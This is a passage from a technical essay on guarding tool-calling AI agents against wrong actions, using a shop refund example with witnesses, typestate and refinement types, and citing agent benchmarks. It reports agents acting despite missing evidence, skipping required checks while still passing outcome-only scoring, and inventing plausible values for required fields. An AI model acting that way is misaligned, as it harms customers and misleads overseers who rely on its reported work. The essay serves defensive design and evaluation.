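A witness is meant to prevent the errors in the second row. On tasks with a single action, requiring a witness would have stopped nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures. The model succeeded on 60.3% of these tasks, and every attempt it made after a complete investigation was correct. In nine of the ten configurations, attempts made after a complete investigation succeeded at least 93% of the time. But the agent would still have to go back and check, and agents in ThinkingBox-Bench often failed to recover after a refusal.

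Witnesses and typestate also cover the third row. The error in the fourth row is partly a dropped obligation, which Rust's types allow. In the first row, the agent makes no call, so the host has nothing to reject. A shop could make refusal a call too, by adding a `decline_refund` tool that requires evidence that the charge is not a duplicate. But the agent could still tell the customer "no" in text without calling the tool.

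Lin and colleagues also tested how agents handle missing evidence by removing one decisive record from each of 43 cases. They ran three configurations, with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. The agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the cases. Adding a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Oddly, the agents became more careful when the requester claimed to have already checked the missing record. A host that requires a witness would refuse all of these actions, because `checkDuplicate` can't create a witness from a missing record.

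As in Concordat's airline test, a score based only on the final result will miss this kind of failure. According to Lin and colleagues, *Near-Miss*, a 2026 paper by Ella Rabinovich and colleagues, shows that agents can skip the checks a policy requires and still leave the database in the expected state. *Near-Miss* examines whether an agent looked up the required information before it changed anything. Lin and colleagues say it only partly tests whether that information concerned the right item, so evidence about C1 might sometimes pass as support for refunding C2. A witness that contains its charge prevents that mix-up.

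### Why no check can settle what the customer wants

CostBench also measures the errors that remain when every call is valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no invalid calls but returned the wrong option in 5.5% of the tasks it finished. Qian and colleagues regard this score mainly as a measure of how well a model understands the request.

Better checks could reduce such errors, but there is an argument that they can't eliminate them. Its first premise is that a verdict depends only on what the check receives:

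```text
verdict = check(call, records, history)
```

The history includes the whole conversation. A compiler has less information, since it runs before the call exists. A second model that judges the call has the same three inputs. If its answers vary at random, the probability of each answer depends only on those inputs.

The second premise is that two customers can match on all three and want different things. Say Ana and Ben have each paid 4,999 cents twice for one order, and each writes, "You charged me twice. Please sort this out." Ana wants the second payment back, while Ben wants to cancel the order and get both payments back. The model proposes refunding one charge in each case. Their customer IDs differ, but an ID doesn't indicate what its owner wants.

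The third premise is that the refund is right for Ana and wrong for Ben. This is usually true of refunds, although in some tasks either customer would be happy with the same result.

The check must therefore accept both calls or reject both. Accepting them gives Ben the wrong outcome, and rejecting them blocks a correct refund for Ana. This applies as much to a proof in F\* as to a JSON Schema.

The second premise is the one a developer can change, because the host can add to the history. If the host asks "Do you want to keep the order?", Ana and Ben will give different answers, and a check can then require the matching action. Any particular wish can therefore be checked, but only as far as the history records it. Another customer may click "keep the order" thinking it means a replacement, and a check couldn't tell that customer from Ana. More questions would distinguish more customers like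 these, but they take up customers' time, and the host can't ask about possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Agents are also poor at recognizing when they need to ask. A quarter of WildToolBench's tasks require the agent to request a missing detail. The best of the 16 models did this correctly in 52% of those tasks and GPT-5 in 32%. Models often called a tool instead.

### Writing the customer's wish as a specification

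If the user's wish isn't in the record, the host could add it before the agent starts. A refinement type or a contract could then refer to it. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically.

A language model translates the user's instruction into a goal in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The goal has a name, a list of parameters and a list of conditions. A model then expands the goal into steps, each with a precondition and a postcondition. When the agent proposes an action, a Prolog program checks whether earlier steps have established the action's precondition. If they haven't, the program returns an error that names the missing step. It also checks the action's input for dangerous patterns, such as a command that deletes files.

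The running example in the paper is the instruction "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The translated goal includes the threshold of 1,000. In simplified form, the plan that follows from it is:

```text
1  check_balance                 requires: nothing          establishes: balance known
2  transfer_money(alice, 500)    requires: balance known    establishes: transfer complete
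   (ask the user to confirm step 2)
```

Step 2 requires the agent to know the balance but no longer requires the balance to exceed 1,000 dollars. With 600 dollars in the account, the plan would permit the transfer once the confirmation was in place. RefineAct runs a Prolog interpreter on the translation and the plan, but only to check that they are well formed, and this plan is well formed. The same mistake in a refund would turn "refund C2 if it's a duplicate" into a rule that the agent must run the duplicate check before refunding C2, whatever the result.

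Even so, the system appears to help. Batole and colleagues tested it on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. In finance, 47% of tasks still failed. Batole and colleagues attribute this to complex authorization steps, where the translation may miss some preconditions.

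These results are hard to interpret. After three rejected attempts, the agent may go ahead with its last proposed action, so the check doesn't always block an action it has rejected. The confirmation that RefineAct inserts already contains a statement of approval, and 21.4% of the agent's actions went through with such a confirmation. The paper also identifies the agent's model as GPT-o1 in one section and GPT-4o-mini in another. If the two sides of the comparison used different models, that difference could explain some of the gain.

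A flawed specification can still be useful because it blocks any wrong call that it doesn't permit. The protection is weakest when the same ambiguity causes errors in both the translation and the agent's call. Ana and Ben wrote the same sentence, so the translator has no basis for giving them different goals. Before the agent acts, the shop could show each customer the translated goal in plain words ("We will return one payment, and you will keep the order"). If Ben reads it, he can correct the goal. Letting customers choose from a few fixed goals on buttons would be more reliable still.

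### The remaining errors in a refund

#### A permitted amount that is wrong

Suppose an order contained a mug for 1,500 cents and a lamp for 3,499, and the mug arrived broken. The model requests a refund of 3,499. The amount is positive and within the balance, so the refinement type accepts it.

Most of the problem goes away if the tool doesn't take the amount as an argument. The model specifies the item, and the host looks up the price. The model can still specify the wrong item, but a confirmation button that shows the item and the amount gives the customer a chance to notice. Goodwill payments are harder because no record determines the right sum. A refinement type can cap them at, say, 1,000 cents, which limits the loss from each mistake but doesn't make the amount right.

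#### The wrong tool among several permitted ones

The shop might also have an `issue_store_credit` tool, which takes the same `DuplicateCharge` as the refund. If a customer asks for money and the model chooses credit, the evidence is still genuine and the call is still legal in the current state. Choosing the wrong tool is a common mistake. WildToolBench groups it with calls that lack information, and the combined category made up 13.1% of GPT-5's errors and 30.7% of errors by xLAM-2-70B, an open model specialized in calling tools.

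The developer can give refunds and store credit different witness types. When a customer clicks "Return the money to my card", the click creates a `ConfirmedRefund`, which the credit tool rejects. The model still chooses which option to propose, and a customer in a hurry may accept store credit without noticing.

#### A needed action that never happens

Type checks examine only the calls an agent makes, so they can't catch a call it leaves out. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated τ²-bench into five languages used in Southeast Asia and used a model to classify the mistakes of an agent running GPT-5-mini. In the fully translated version, missed actions and broken guidelines each occurred just over six times per 100 agent turns, compared with 0.91 times for wrong tool arguments and 0.12 times for calls that broke a tool's schema. The order of the leading errors was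 the same in English. The simulated customers also made critical errors in 21% of the English runs, so they may have caused some of the agent's apparent mistakes.

When the steps are known in advance, the host can perform them itself, as with the background job that sends refund notices. The host can also check for unfinished work when the agent tries to end the conversation. RefineAct checks for the postcondition of the plan's last step and, if it is missing, sends the agent back with suggestions for actions that could establish it. Neither method covers a request that nobody recorded. For example, a customer might mention while complaining about a double charge that the delivery address is wrong, and the agent could settle the refund but leave the address uncorrected.

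#### False data from a trusted source

A card payment often begins as an authorization, which holds money on the card and lapses if the shop never collects the money. Suppose the payment company's data mistakenly lists the authorization C2 as a collected payment. `checkDuplicate` finds two payments for one order and creates a witness, the customer confirms, and the shop sends the customer 4,999 cents it never received. Every type is correct, but the types depend on the assumption that the payment company's data is accurate, which is false here.

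Agents are unlikely to notice a false record by themselves. When Lin and colleagues changed one field in a record so that an action was no longer allowed, the probability that an agent took the action fell by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points. This is the right response to a true record, but it means that a false record can influence the agent just as strongly. Lin and colleagues also mention EnvTrustBench, a 2026 benchmark on agents that rely too readily on outdated or manipulated information.

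Version numbers can expose a stale witness, but not a record that was false from the start. A second source helps with false records if its errors are independent of the first source's. For example, the shop could compare the payment company's data with its own bank statement before refunding anything above a certain sum. If the statement takes two days to arrive, the shop has to choose between a slower refund and a less certain one.

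#### A specification that is wrong

SafeActBench contained an error of this kind. Before the main experiment, Lin and colleagues tested their automatic evaluator on correct solutions that gathered the evidence in unusual ways, and it rejected four because it mishandled dates. They fixed the mistake and reran the tests, including 50 solutions with outdated evidence or evidence about the wrong item. The evaluator correctly rejected all 50. A refund host needs both correct and incorrect examples like these, because a specification can be too strict or too loose.

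Independent review also helps. For 120 cases, two annotators worked out what the action required without seeing the benchmark's list. They agreed on whether a requirement was necessary in 93.4% of judgments, and on whether the agent's evidence had established it in 86.7%. A third person settled their disagreements. Two managers at the shop might disagree about whether a refund has to wait until both payments have cleared, and it is better to find out before a developer writes the rule. Review won't reveal a situation that no reviewer thought of.

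#### A value invented to fill a required field

Suppose `issue_refund` has a required field `reason`, with the options "duplicate", "damaged" and "late". A customer writes only "I'd like my money back." In strict mode, if the model makes the call, it has to pick one of the three reasons. Any of them passes the schema, and the shop has no record that would contradict it.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, reports that models tend to invent plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking for them. It cites a study of unclear instructions that attributes this to models being trained to predict the next token. Making a field required can make this worse. If the field were optional, the model could leave it out, and the host could detect that it was missing and ask the customer.

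The developer can add an option such as "not stated", or let the host set the reason from the witness, which shows that the charge is a duplicate. For names, addresses and numbers, the host can require the value to appear in the customer's messages or the shop's records. This catches invented values, but not a real value used in the wrong place, such as the customer's old address.

| Error | What helps | What remains |
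|---|---|---|
| A call before its inputs exist | Typed programs, witnesses, typestate | The agent may not recover from the refusal |
| An action before the evidence is complete | A witness that contains its charge | Evidence that nobody listed as necessary |
| A misunderstood wish | A question, or a goal the customer can correct | Customers who give the same answers but want different things |
| A wrong translation of the instruction | Fixed goals, plain-language confirmation | An ambiguity that misleads both the translator and the agent |
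| A permitted but wrong amount | A price lookup by the host, a refinement that caps the sum | The wrong item, or a goodwill payment of the wrong size |
| The wrong permitted tool | A separate witness for each remedy | A wrong proposal that the customer accepts |
| A needed action that never happens | Automatic follow-up, a check at the end of the conversation | Requests that nobody recorded |
| False data from a trusted source | A second, independent source | Errors that both sources share |
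| A wrong specification | Examples to accept and reject, independent review | Situations that nobody considered |
| An invented value | A "not stated" option, values filled in by the host | A real value used in the wrong place |
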